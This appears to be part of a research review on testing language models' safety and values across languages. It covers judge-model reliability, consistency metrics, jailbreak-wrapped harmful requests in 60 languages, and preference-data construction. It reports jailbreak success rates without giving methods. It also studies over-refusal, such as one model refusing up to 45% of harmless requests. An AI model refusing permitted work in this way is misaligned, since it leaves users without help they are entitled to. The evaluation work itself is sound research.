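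Differences in scoring can also make studies appear to disagree. Bu and colleagues and Qin and colleagues both tested an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, on MultiJail before training it. Both found a failure rate of 7.3% in English, and they found similar rates in Bengali, 33% and 35% respectively. In Swahili, however, Bu and colleagues reported 31% and Qin and colleagues reported 99%. The most likely explanation is that only Qin and colleagues counted garbled answers as failures.

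Answers in the wrong language also need their own label. The safest model that Krasnodębska and colleagues tested, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, gave unsafe answers to at most 2% of harmful requests in any language, but it nearly always refused with the same English sentence. The refusal protects the partner in the snooping case, but a user who reads no English doesn't learn why the model won't help. A tester can record the decision and the language separately, as in this example of the snooping request in Swahili.

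| Answer | Decision | Language | Likely remedy if it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines in Swahili | Safe | Right | None |
| Declines in English | Safe | Wrong | Training on the language of replies |
| Warns the user, then explains a method | Unsafe | Right | Safety training that reaches Swahili |
| Writes garbled Swahili | Unintelligible | Unclear | Better general ability in Swahili |

Value questions have no safe or unsafe answer, so testers often make them multiple choice, for example by asking how far the model agrees that adult children must house their parents. Letter answers are easy to compare across languages, but a model may choose a letter because of its position in the list. A model that always picks the first option will give the same answer in all five forms, whatever its view on housing parents. Testers can detect this by reversing the options or asking about the opposite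 statement. Translation can also skew the comparison, because a phrase like "somewhat agree" can be stronger in one language than in another. Multiple choice also prevents the model from answering without a verdict, so testers should collect free-text answers too and label the considerations, factual claims and leaning in each.

### The safety institutes' joint tests

AI safety institutes from several governments have tried out much of this procedure together. According to an outline by Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, the first joint exercise in 2024 tested Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics, reading and general knowledge. The exercise showed that multilingual testing was feasible and that the institutes needed to agree on their methods.

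The second exercise, described in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), dealt with safety. Singapore led a group that also included Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They began with 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick a model out of its rules). The institutes translated these into nine languages, though not every set into every language, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore then ran the prompts on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. A third model and people at the institutes both labelled the answers, and the human label counted where the two differed.

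On average across languages, people accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages scored slightly below English, and protection against jailbreaks was weakest. On privacy, however, one model scored about 14 points lower in English than in its best other language.

The lessons about method are probably more useful than these scores, because the main results come from a single run of two models. The translators had instructions to leave personal names unchanged, and Vij and colleagues later concluded that English names had made some prompts a mix of languages. The Canadian team wrote its Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers by Canadian law. T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* is out of copyright in Canada, so a prompt meant to test copyright violations was harmless there. Some answers made too little sense to count as acceptable or unacceptable,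 so the institutes added a "not applicable" label during the exercise.

The judge and the human labellers disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Most often, the judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. One prompt was about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model advised consulting a lawyer but also explained what the test would need, and the judge passed the answer while the human labeller did not. Japanese has plenty of training text, so a language being high-resource doesn't guarantee that the judge is reliable in it. Most languages had only a few labellers, so some of the disagreement may also come from individual labellers being stricter.

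The third exercise moved on to AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

### Checking the judge

Large tests need judge models, because nobody can read hundreds of thousands of answers. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested such judges on five datasets with the same content in several languages. The judges' verdicts were much less consistent in low-resource languages, and neither larger judges nor those with multilingual training did better. Researchers often don't check how reliable a judge is in each language they test. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists studies that don't report reliability separately for each language, including one that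 relied on GPT-4's agreement with people on an English test.

A weak judge can make a language look safer than it is. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of harmful requests in both English and Telugu. The judge catches 95% of the unsafe answers in English but only 70% in Telugu, and in both languages it wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. It will report 11.3% for English and 8.8% for Telugu. If native speakers have labelled enough answers to estimate these error rates, the tester can correct the result:

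$$r=\frac{r_{\text{judge}}-b}{a-b}$$

Here a is the share of unsafe answers the judge catches, b is the share of safe answers it wrongly flags, and r is the corrected rate. In both languages, r is 10%.

Many published checks of judge models against human labels are weaker than they look, because the annotators often read translations. Qin and colleagues report that human labels matched their judge's more than 97% of the time, but their annotators read English machine translations. Zhang and colleagues found at least 93% agreement on whether answers were safe, using native speakers for three languages and Google Translate for the others. Checks based on translations test whether the judge applied the safety rules properly more than whether it understood a language such as Javanese. They are weakest for garbled answers, because a translation can make nonsense read smoothly. Even on the translations,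 Qin's annotators agreed with each other less often about invalid answers (90.2%) than about safe or unsafe ones (about 96%).

High agreement can also be a product of easy cases. If a model refuses nearly everything, two judges will mostly agree even if neither reads carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. Two judges in Larsen's study agreed on 89.1% of labels, but kappa was only 0.62, which implies chance alone would have produced about 71% agreement.

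The choice of judge can change the measured failure rate, even when it is averaged over ten languages. When Qin and colleagues had three judges score the same answers from the untrained Qwen-3-8B on a different test set, the failure rates were 22.1%, 17.2% and 19.6%. A tester should therefore use the same judge throughout a comparison and have at least two native speakers per language label a sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample should include extra answers that begin with a warning or on which two judges disagree, since judges often make errors on these. The tester then has to give those answers less weight when estimating the judge's error rates.

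### Comparing the answers

Let s_f be the share of requests the model handles correctly in form f, and let m be the number of forms. Testers should calculate each s_f separately for harmful requests and benign twins.

$$\bar s=\frac{1}{m}\sum_f s_f,\qquad s_{\min}=\min_f s_f,\qquad \text{Var}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_f (s_f-\bar s)^2$$

The three scores are the mean, the worst-form score and the variance across forms. Bu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen2.5-7B gave safe answers to an average of 59.6% of harmful requests across ten languages. Only its Bengali score was within 25 points of that mean. It scored 93.3% in English and 6.1% in Swahili, its worst language. The variance was 0.13, equivalent to a standard deviation of 36 points. The worst-form score is much more informative than the mean for a user who writes in Swahili.

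Pairwise agreement is harder to interpret. If a model refuses a request in six languages and complies in four, 15 pairs of languages agree on refusing and 6 on complying, so the score is 21 out of 45, or 0.47. With ten forms and two labels, the lowest possible score is 0.44, from a five-five split, so a score near 0.5 is very poor. If only one language differs from the other nine, the score is 0.8.

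Suppose a model fails on 10 of 100 requests in English and on 10 different ones in Swahili. Both languages score 90%, so the variance between languages is zero, but average agreement is only 0.80. A model that refuses each request with probability 0.9, independently each time and in every language, would have almost the same expected agreement (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), even though language has no effect on its answers.

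Repeats within one language separate the two cases. If the first model's failures are stable, its repeated English answers will always agree, while the second model's will agree only 82% of the time. Agreement among repeats should therefore be the baseline for agreement across forms. If a model refuses a request with probability p in one form and q in another, the average agreement within forms (W) and the agreement between them (B) are related by

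$$W-B=(p-q)^2$$

With p at 0.9 and q at 0.5, repeated answers agree with probability 0.82 in one form and 0.50 in the other, which averages 0.66. Answers from different forms agree with probability 0.50. The difference of 0.16 is due to form. To estimate W from real samples, the tester should exclude comparisons of an answer with itself.

Randomness still matters to users even when it is unrelated to language. The model that refuses with probability 0.9 refuses in all ten languages only about 35% of the time, so someone who tries each language once will probably get the instructions.

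Perfect agreement doesn't prove good behaviour, since a model that is wrong in every form also scores 1. For harmful requests, a simple safeguard is to pair each one with a matching benign request and count the pair as correct only if the model refuses the first and helps with the second. A model that always refuses or always complies then scores zero. For images, some researchers simply report how much the rate of unsafe answers changes between text and image versions.

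### Setting the pass criteria

The developer should write down the pass criteria before running the test. With this many measures, a disappointing model will usually do well on one of them, and the developer will be tempted to decide afterwards that this was the one that mattered. The criteria for the snooping request and others of similar severity might look like this.

| Measure | Example criterion |
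|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | Below 2% in every form, allowing for sampling error |
| Over-refusal of benign twins | At most 5 points higher than in formal typed English |
| Unintelligible or wrong-language answers | Below 5% in every form |
| Agreement across forms | At most 0.02 below agreement among repeats |
| Judge errors | Measured by native speakers in every language |

The acceptable rate of unsafe answers depends on how much harm they could cause. Two in a hundred may be tolerable for minor copyright questions but would be unacceptable for instructions on making a nerve agent.

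Small tests cannot support strict criteria. If a model gives no unsafe answers to 300 different requests, its true rate of unsafe answers could still be about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 2% takes about 150 requests in each form, without a single failure. Ten answers to one request do not replace ten requests, because they share its wording and topic. The worst-form score also tends to be too low. If a model's true score is 90% in all ten languages and each language is tested on 100 requests, the worst language will typically score about 85% by chance. The developer should retest that language on new requests before concluding that it has a problem, and should keep the first result even if the second is better.

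The Frontier Model Forum advises against a single overall score and recommends separate results by language, by dialect or script, and by type of harm. It also recommends that developers test the model and the finished product separately. Many products add a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers, and a filter that catches a harmful request in English may miss it in Swahili. A model that passes on its own can still fail in the product if the filter blocks harmless Swahili questions, and a good filter can hide the failures of the model behind it.

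## What tests show across languages

The best open models now refuse harmful requests about as reliably in dozens of other languages as in English. Answers to moral and political questions still change with the language, and it is harder to say which of those changes are faults.

### Which value questions split by language

Labat and colleagues tested whether a model expresses the same values in different languages. To avoid machine translation, they used the European Values Study, which human translators had already put into Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. They screened more than thirty open models on ten questions, then gave the seven most consistent, all from 2024, another fourteen. Each question had five possible answers, mostly ranging from strong agreement to strong disagreement. To separate the effect of language from that of prompt layout,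 they put the answers in all 120 possible orders, labelled them with letters or numbers, and ended the prompt in three different ways. Each model therefore answered each question 720 times per language.

One question was whether children have a duty to care for ailing parents, which is similar to the third request in the running example. For each model, the table shows the number of languages, out of eight, in which the most common answer was to agree, stay neutral or disagree. The last column is the pairwise agreement calculated from these counts.

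| Model | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.25 |

Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.25, the lowest possible consistency score with eight languages and three labels. Model size doesn't explain the ranking well, since the largest Qwen model came second to last.

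On other questions the same models were almost unanimous. In all eight languages, all seven rejected giving men priority over women for jobs. Apart from one neutral answer, they all agreed that gay couples make equally good parents. Answers varied most by language on questions about work and family: whether people need a job to develop their talents, whether work should come before spare time, whether having children is a duty to society, and the question about parents.

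Counting the most common answers treats a narrow lead and a unanimous answer alike. Labat and colleagues therefore also measured how much a model's answer depends on the language, using mutual information:

$$I(R;L)=H(R)-H(R\mid L),\qquad H(R)=-\sum_r p(r)\log_2 p(r)$$

R is the answer, L is the language, and p(r) is the share of prompts that get answer r. The entropy H(R) measures uncertainty about the answer in bits. It is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1.58 if it agrees, stays neutral and disagrees equally often. H(R | L) is the uncertainty that remains once the language is known. The difference between the two, I(R;L), is the part that language explains. For Qwen2.5-7B on the question about parents, language explained 0.88 of the 1.55 bits of uncertainty. On the question about men's priority for jobs, language explained only 0.12 bits on average across the seven models.

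Labat and colleagues found that shuffling the options changed the answers about as much, in bits, as changing the language. But there are 120 orders and only eight languages, and after they normalized for this, language was more informative than order in every model. The effect of language is therefore real, but a tester who used only one order of options per language could easily confuse it with the effect of order.

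Labat and colleagues suspect that training models to be harmless made their answers uniform on the topics it covers, such as discrimination and the environment, but had much less effect on answers about work and family. Results from Vicario and colleagues fit this only partly. They asked GPT-4o-mini how far 13 actions can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), in the survey languages of about 90 countries and territories. The model gave low scores to benefit fraud, fare dodging, tax cheating and bribe-taking almost everywhere. But its answers on political violence were generally more permissive than people's and varied more between countries, although harmlessness training surely covers violence. One survey question is weak evidence, and Vicario and colleagues point out that the answer may depend on how the model interprets the severity of the violence.

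### Whether the differences match the speakers

A difference between languages is easier to defend if it matches a difference between the people who speak them.

Vicario and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini 13 questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study and compared its answers with people's. They asked each question ten times per language and averaged the scores. For countries surveyed in several languages, they weighted the model's scores to match, so Canada's score was 77% English and 23% French. The model did not reliably give similar answers in languages from the same family. Western countries were also closer to the rest of the world in the model's answers than in the surveys, mainly because its scores on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex clustered in the range typical of Western countries.

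The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the error. It describes the model as stricter on these personal questions than people outside the West, but also as close to Western views, which are more accepting. The narrowing is the safer result, and it comes from a small, old model.

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested open models on moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. A 2026 revision covers 13 models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. Two of the four datasets were originally in English and one in Chinese, and the researchers translated these into the other languages. For the fourth, UniMoral, speakers of each language judged 194 dilemmas in that language, which removes the advantage English might get from English-speaking judges. The models still agreed most with the English speakers, as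 measured by weighted F-score.

| Language | Score against its own speakers |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

The Hindi score looks more like models failing at the task than like models holding firm values that differ from those of Hindi speakers, because each dilemma offers two actions, and if each is right about half the time, a model that always chose the same one would score about 0.33. The Chinese dataset has a similar problem. Models did best on it in Russian, and slightly better in English than in Chinese, but the Russian score was only 0.51, roughly what guessing would give on a balanced set of yes-or-no items.

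The models' explanations differed less across languages than their verdicts did. Farid and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B classify the ethical reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B, their best model. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges actions by their consequences, was the most common kind in five of the six languages. Hindi was the exception, with more reasoning from duties and rules. Farid and colleagues note that this is consistent with research on South Asian moral norms. However, they found no significant link between the moral values of Hindi, Arabic or Chinese speakers and the models' choices in those languages. With 194 dilemmas per language, the test could have missed a weak link.

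Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, proposes that differences in a model's answers across languages could reflect the institutions their speakers live under. In countries where officials are corrupt and rules unreliable, people may write about bribery or tax evasion as a sensible way to cope, and a model could absorb that attitude along with the language. If so, answers should differ most between languages when the right answer depends on how well institutions work, and languages from countries with similar institutions should get similar answers.

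Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated how acceptable various actions were, from 1 to 5, in nine languages. The languages ranged from Danish, spoken in a country with very little corruption, to Bengali. The first study used 48,128 ratings, and its questions named the institution openly, for example by asking about an informal payment to an official for a permit. The standard deviation of average ratings across languages was about a fifth of a point, no larger than for private dilemmas such as deceiving a friend.

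The second study added versions that left the state of the institutions unclear. Ratings of these varied more between languages than ratings of private dilemmas (p = 0.007). But Powdthavee's main preregistered comparison, between the unclear and explicit versions, was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Differences between languages were also not significantly correlated with differences in corruption, rule of law and press freedom (a correlation of 0.16, p = 0.21). The correlation rose to 0.52 without Chinese, but Powdthavee decided to leave Chinese out after seeing the data.

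One registered prediction did succeed. The correlation was higher for the unclear versions (0.16) than for the explicit ones (−0.28), with p = 0.036. This result is weaker than it looks, because neither correlation passed its own test and the calculation treats the 36 pairs of languages as independent, although they come from only nine languages.

Powdthavee proposes that words like "bribe" trigger a trained response that is the same in every language, and that differences appear only when such words are missing. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Still, testers can easily act on the idea by writing some value questions that don't name the sensitive issue, since users often describe a situation without labelling it.

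Taken together, these studies give little support to the intuitive hypothesis that a model picks up a community's values by working in its language.

### The language of the question and the language of the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. When someone asks such a model a question in Chinese, it may also reason in Chinese. If its verdict changes, an ordinary test can't show whether the language of the question or the language of the reasoning caused the change. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) separated the two effects in four steps in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*.

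First, they collected dilemmas in which someone asks whether they behaved badly. They took 847 from a Reddit forum and adapted another 1,048 from a Chinese benchmark, then translated each set into the other language. Second, they gave each dilemma to a model in four conditions, combining a question in English or Chinese with reasoning in English or Chinese. They set the reasoning language with an instruction, for example that the model was a native Chinese speaker who thinks only in Chinese. Third, they recorded the share of verdicts in each condition that blamed the person asking. Fourth, they worked out how far this share moved when only one of the two languages changed:

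$$\Delta_{\text{question}}=\tfrac12\sum_{r}\big|Y(\text{zh},r)-Y(\text{en},r)\big|,\qquad \Delta_{\text{reasoning}}=\tfrac12\sum_{q}\big|Y(q,\text{zh})-Y(q,\text{en})\big|$$

Y(q, r) is the share of verdicts that assign blame when the question is in language q and the reasoning is in language r. "En" stands for English and "zh" for Chinese. Suppose a model produced these shares.

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
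|---|---|---|
| Question in English | 45% | 37% |
| Question in Chinese | 42% | 36% |

Changing the reasoning language moves the share by an average of 7 points (8 in the first row and 6 in the second), while changing the question language moves it by an average of 2 (3 in one column and 1 in the other). An ordinary test would compare only 45% with 36%, which would show the 9-point gap but not its cause.

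Across nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, changing the reasoning language shifted the share by 7.16 points on the Reddit dilemmas and 6.88 on the Chinese ones. Changing the question language shifted it by 3.46 and 3.34 points. Li and colleagues conclude that the reasoning language matters about twice as much. The models were already more lenient than people, and most became even more lenient when both languages were Chinese.

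That conclusion holds for averages but not for individual verdicts. Li and colleagues also counted how many verdicts flipped when they changed only the question language or only the reasoning language. On the Reddit dilemmas, the two changes flipped roughly equal numbers of verdicts in every model. On the Chinese dilemmas, changing the question language flipped clearly more verdicts in four of the nine models, and about 1.7 times as many in Claude Sonnet 4. The two measures can give different results because flips in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Changing the question language seems to flip verdicts in both directions, while changing the reasoning language also makes them more lenient overall.

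One possible fix is to have the model always reason in English and then reply in the user's language. Some models may already come close to this, since Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini could not be made to reason in Chinese. On these results, the fix should remove much of the average shift towards leniency but leave many differences in individual verdicts. For half of the Reddit dilemmas whose verdict changed between all-English and all-Chinese, switching either the question or the reasoning alone to Chinese would have been enough to change it. The figure for the Chinese dilemmas was 41%. Keeping the reasoning in English does not help in these cases, because the Chinese question is enough to change the verdict.

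Another possible fix is to adjust how severely the model judges. Li and colleagues analysed which moral considerations made each model harsher or milder and found that their ranking barely changed between conditions (average correlation 0.88). The models seemed to keep the same priorities but apply them more leniently in Chinese, which should be easier to correct than a different set of priorities. But a general shift in severity can't correct verdicts that flip in both directions, so a developer who wants the same verdict in both languages also has to work on how the model interprets the question.

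There are other reasons not to settle on English reasoning yet. Reasoning in Chinese was about a quarter as long, and shorter reasoning tended to come with milder verdicts, so less deliberation may explain part of the effect. If so, asking for fuller reasoning in Chinese might work as well and keep the reasoning readable for the user. Some Chinese models also ignored the instruction to reason in English. When Li and colleagues kept only models that followed instructions well, the ratio on the Chinese dilemmas fell from about 2 to 1.6. The experiment covers only two high-resource languages, so it can't show whether Hindi or Swahili would behave like Chinese.

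### The foreign-language effect in people

People's moral judgements can also depend on the language they are using. Bilingual people tend to make more utilitarian choices when they consider a dilemma in a foreign language than in their native one, which psychologists call the foreign-language effect. The standard example is whether to push one person off a footbridge to stop a runaway tram from killing five. A common explanation is that a foreign language carries less emotional weight, so the thought of pushing someone is less upsetting.

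Li and colleagues draw a cautious parallel with their own results and suggest that the shift in models may not be a failure of training. The parallel is loose. They describe the shift in people as a move towards leniency, but a utilitarian judgement can be harsh, as when someone is blamed for refusing to sacrifice one person to save five. Models also don't have a native language in the way people do. English comes closest for most of them because it dominates their training. If it counts as their native language, they should become more utilitarian in languages they know less well. Farid and colleagues found the opposite in Hindi, where the model they analysed reasoned less from consequences and more from duties.

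The comparison is also flawed because the foreign-language effect occurs in people using a second language, while chatbot users often write in their first. A Chinese speaker who asks a chatbot in Chinese about a family quarrel feels the full emotional weight of the language. If the answer is milder than an English speaker would get, the cause is in the model, and the user has no way of noticing. Bilingual people can at least think a dilemma through again in their other language. Even if models had learned the effect from human writing, developers would still have to decide whether to keep it.

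### Refusals in 60 languages

The largest recent comparison for harmful requests is by Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*. They used language models to turn 200 requests from HarmBench, a public test set, into templates in 60 languages. Each template has a slot in place of the harmful detail, which can be filled with a generic harmful term, a local one, or a harmless one that produces a benign twin of the request. They made a second test in 44 languages from 500 requests in another collection, WildGuardMix, many of which put the harmful question inside a more elaborate story.

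The table gives their main results in percent. The first three columns of figures show unsafe-answer rates on HarmBench, and the last two show the share of benign twins the model refused.

| Model | Original English | Translated | Localized | Twins refused, HarmBench | Twins refused, WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 17.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31.8 | 45.1 |
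| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 25.1 | 29.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 | 12.8 |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 10.2 | 12.2 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 4.6 | 6.1 |

The first two rows show a large change from the older Qwen2.5-7B, which was far less safe in Swahili than in English. Some open models now give few unsafe answers outside English. Developers still have to check, because testing only in English can miss the problem. Olmo-3.1-32B gave no unsafe answers to the English requests but answered about one in seven of the translated ones unsafely.

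Llama-3.3-70B did worst in English. After translation, Gemma-4-31B's unsafe-answer rate fell from 6.5% to 4.2% on HarmBench but rose from 0.8% to 3.2% on WildGuardMix. An English score therefore can't predict scores in other languages, even roughly, and neither can the gap between English and other languages measured on a different set of prompts.

These comparisons don't isolate language completely. The English column uses the original requests, while the translated requests have new wording and new details filled into their templates. Both differences can affect the results. Neuwinger and colleagues found that many templates drew unsafe answers with some harmful fillings and refusals with others, and that trying only one filling missed about half of the templates that could fail. On WildGuardMix, paraphrases drew unsafe answers more often than the main template in all seven models, by up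 to 3.7 points, though not on HarmBench. Still, wording alone is unlikely to explain Olmo's rise from 0% to 13.7%, since its rate went up in nearly every language on both tests.

Neuwinger and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe only if the model went along with the harmful request. Garbled answers therefore counted as safe, which might explain part of Llama's better results outside English. The averages can also hide a high rate of unsafe answers in a single language. For example, if 59 languages had no unsafe answers and one had 24%, the average would be 0.4%.

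Neuwinger and colleagues also wrapped localized requests in ten kinds of jailbreak. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B still gave unsafe answers at most 0.2% of the time. Apertus-v1.5-8B's rate rose from 1.8% on plain requests to 24.6%, and the two older Apertus models reached about 31%.

All eight models are open, so the results don't show how Claude, GPT-6 or Gemini 4 would behave. Each prompt uses only one language, so the results also don't show how any of the eight would handle the Hindi-English version of the snooping request.

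### What local details reveal

A translated request usually keeps the original's cultural references. An English prompt about an American extremist group is still about that group when translated into Indonesian, and few Indonesians would ask about it. In their localized prompts, Neuwinger and colleagues replaced these references with groups, events or institutions that speakers of the language would know, and adjusted the rest of the sentence where necessary.

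The localized prompts were expected to widen the range of the test rather than to be harder, and most models refused them more often. Localization lowered the unsafe-answer rate in five of seven models on HarmBench and six of seven on WildGuardMix. Apertus-8B was an exception on HarmBench, where its rate rose from 10.1% to 12.2%.

When Neuwinger and colleagues kept the wording of requests fixed and changed only whether the details were local or generic, the two versions led to unsafe answers about equally often, but frequently on different requests. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of requests that failed in both versions by the number that failed in at least one, was between 0.40 and 0.45. For example, if each version makes a model fail on ten requests and six of these are the same, fourteen requests fail in total and the index is 6/14, or 0.43. A tester who used only translated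 prompts would report ten failures and miss the other four.

For those four requests, the model's rule against the harm evidently depends on details it saw in training. It may recognise a well-known extremist movement and refuse to write its propaganda, but treat a regional one as an ordinary political party. Translating the prompts into more languages won't find such gaps, because every translation names the same well-known movement.

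Localization can also change how harmful a request is. Neuwinger and colleagues gave each localized prompt the harm label of its English original. They acknowledge that a local slur or extremist group can make the new version more severe. A higher rate of unsafe answers on localized prompts may therefore be more serious than it looks, and a lower rate may partly reflect requests that are more obviously harmful. The missed failures still count, but this limits what the average rates can show.

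### The cost of refusing too much

GPT-OSS-20B almost never helped with a harmful request, but it also refused 32% of the benign twins (harmless requests that resemble harmful ones) on HarmBench and 45% on WildGuardMix. It could easily refuse a user who asks how to recover their own deleted messages. Similarly, Apertus-v1.5-8B gave far fewer unsafe answers than the original Apertus-8B but refused more than twice as many harmless requests.

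Some of those refusals may have been reasonable. Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety experts to check a sample of prompts in 11 of the languages, which the experts spoke. The experts accepted 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the benign ones, often because a softened or fictional version still seemed harmful to them. If about a third of the benign twins are doubtful, an expert could in principle defend all of GPT-OSS-20B's refusals on HarmBench, where it refused 32% of them. If the same proportion is doubtful on WildGuardMix, where it refused 45%, some of its refusals there were unwarranted.

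Comparing models on the same harmless twins avoids most of this problem. On HarmBench, Qwen3.5-27B refused 3.5% of the twins and was just as safe as GPT-OSS-20B on the translated harmful requests. A model can therefore be safe in many languages without refusing nearly a third of the twins. But Qwen's advantage depended on the prompts being simple. It refused 17% of the twins on WildGuardMix and 31% of harmless requests wrapped in jailbreak wording, often because it reacted to that wording instead of what the user was asking for.

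## Writing multilingual example answers and preference data

The most direct way to close these gaps is to show the model good answers in the languages where it fails. In the simplest version, described in *The Language Barrier* (2024), developers translate each English prompt and its answer into every target language, combine the translations with the originals, and fine-tune the model on the whole set with the usual loss. The model then trains directly on Swahili examples, for instance, so its behaviour in Swahili no longer depends only on side effects of English training.

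DPO also needs a worse answer to each prompt. For the snooping request in Swahili, both the refusal and the rejected instructions should be in Swahili, because if the refusals were in English, the model could reduce its loss just by learning to reply in English. The request to recover one's own messages needs the opposite pair, with useful steps preferred to a refusal. For the question about ageing parents, the preferred answer could weigh duty and independence with the emphasis the developer has chosen, and the rejected one could give a verdict the user didn't ask for.

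### Where the examples come from

| Source | Cost | Coverage | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations of English data | Low, but much higher with proofreading | Any language with decent translation software | Lost details, stiff wording, foreign references |
| Native writers | High | Few languages | Untypical writers, content that differs between languages |
| Text from a language model | Low per example | Dozens of languages | The model's own values, wrong labels |
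| Preferences from people in each country | High | A handful of countries | Candidate answers that are too alike, real disagreement treated as error |

Translation helps consistency because the answers have the same content in every language. Qin and colleagues took their training prompts from XSafety, a set of 2,800 prompts in ten languages. Its makers used machine translation, had professionals proofread the results twice, and inspected a random 10%, of which more than 99% passed. Few developers could afford to do that for 60 languages. Even a perfect translation keeps the English content, so an answer about parents that opens with "setting boundaries" will open the same way in Hindi.

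Native speakers can write the questions people in their country would ask and the answers they would expect. Native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese worked on *CARE* (2025), a preference dataset about culture, for $18 an hour. Most were international students, who probably know foreign customs better than most people in their home countries do. There may also be too little text written by native speakers. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) describes a training set in six languages that used native speakers' writing where possible, to avoid translation errors, and filled gaps in lower-resource languages with translated and template-based text.

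Without a shared brief, native writers' answers can also differ in substance. If Hindi writers put duty to parents first and French writers don't, the model will learn a difference between languages that the developer never chose.

Language models can write examples much more cheaply. Krasnodębska and colleagues generated over 100,000 prompts per language in 12 European languages, then filtered them to just over 4,000 preference pairs per language. They kept a pair only if two safety classifiers agreed that the prompt was harmful and the refusal was safe. Llama-3.1-70B wrote the refusals, and a version of it with its refusal behaviour removed wrote the harmful answers. A manual audit of 1,200 preferred answers found that all were valid refusals. But because the preferred answer is always a refusal, nothing in the data discourages the model from refusing harmless requests.

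Language models can also turn survey answers into preference data about values. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 people from each of 20 countries in a 92-country survey, matching the population by sex, age and education. They kept only questions about what people ought to do. A language model then turned each person's answers into everyday scenarios with two replies, one in line with the person's views and one opposed to them. This produced about 500,000 preference pairs, all in English so that differences in language would not obscure differences in values.

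Agarwal and colleagues used these pairs to train a separate version of Llama-3.1-8B for each of five countries. They compared its answers to 900 dilemmas with country profiles from a different survey, and the error was up to 27.7% lower than with the alternatives they tried. The profiles describe middle managers, who may not be typical of their countries. People in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the trained models' answers more typical of national values, but they saw only prompts on which the two models' automated scores differed most, so their judgments show the direction of the change but not how often a user would notice it. *PALMs* (2026) takes a similar approach with human preferences, training one model per country after translating the Hindi, Portuguese, French and Italian data into English.

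Training by country avoids using language as a proxy for culture. For example, *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) separates its preference data into 22 countries that share Modern Standard Arabic, whereas sorting the same data by language alone would group them all together.

### What training does with disagreement

Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected at Meta and described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), was the largest open multilingual set of human preferences when it came out. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who earned between $28 and $90 an hour. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can see directly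 how much those people disagree.

Before collecting the set, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. Each person chose between answers to everyday requests, such as a wedding toast or advice on talking to one's mother. The answers differed either in whether they leaned towards tradition or secular views, or in whether they leaned towards security or self-expression. People within each country disagreed widely along both dimensions, but the dimensions explained little of the difference between countries.

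This seems to conflict with a result from Agarwal and colleagues, who used people's survey answers to predict which of five countries they came from with 89.4% accuracy. Both results can be true, because a classifier can combine small differences over dozens of questions even when people within each country are divided on every question. The survey questions were also much more directly about values than a request for a wedding toast is. The question about ageing parents is somewhere in between.

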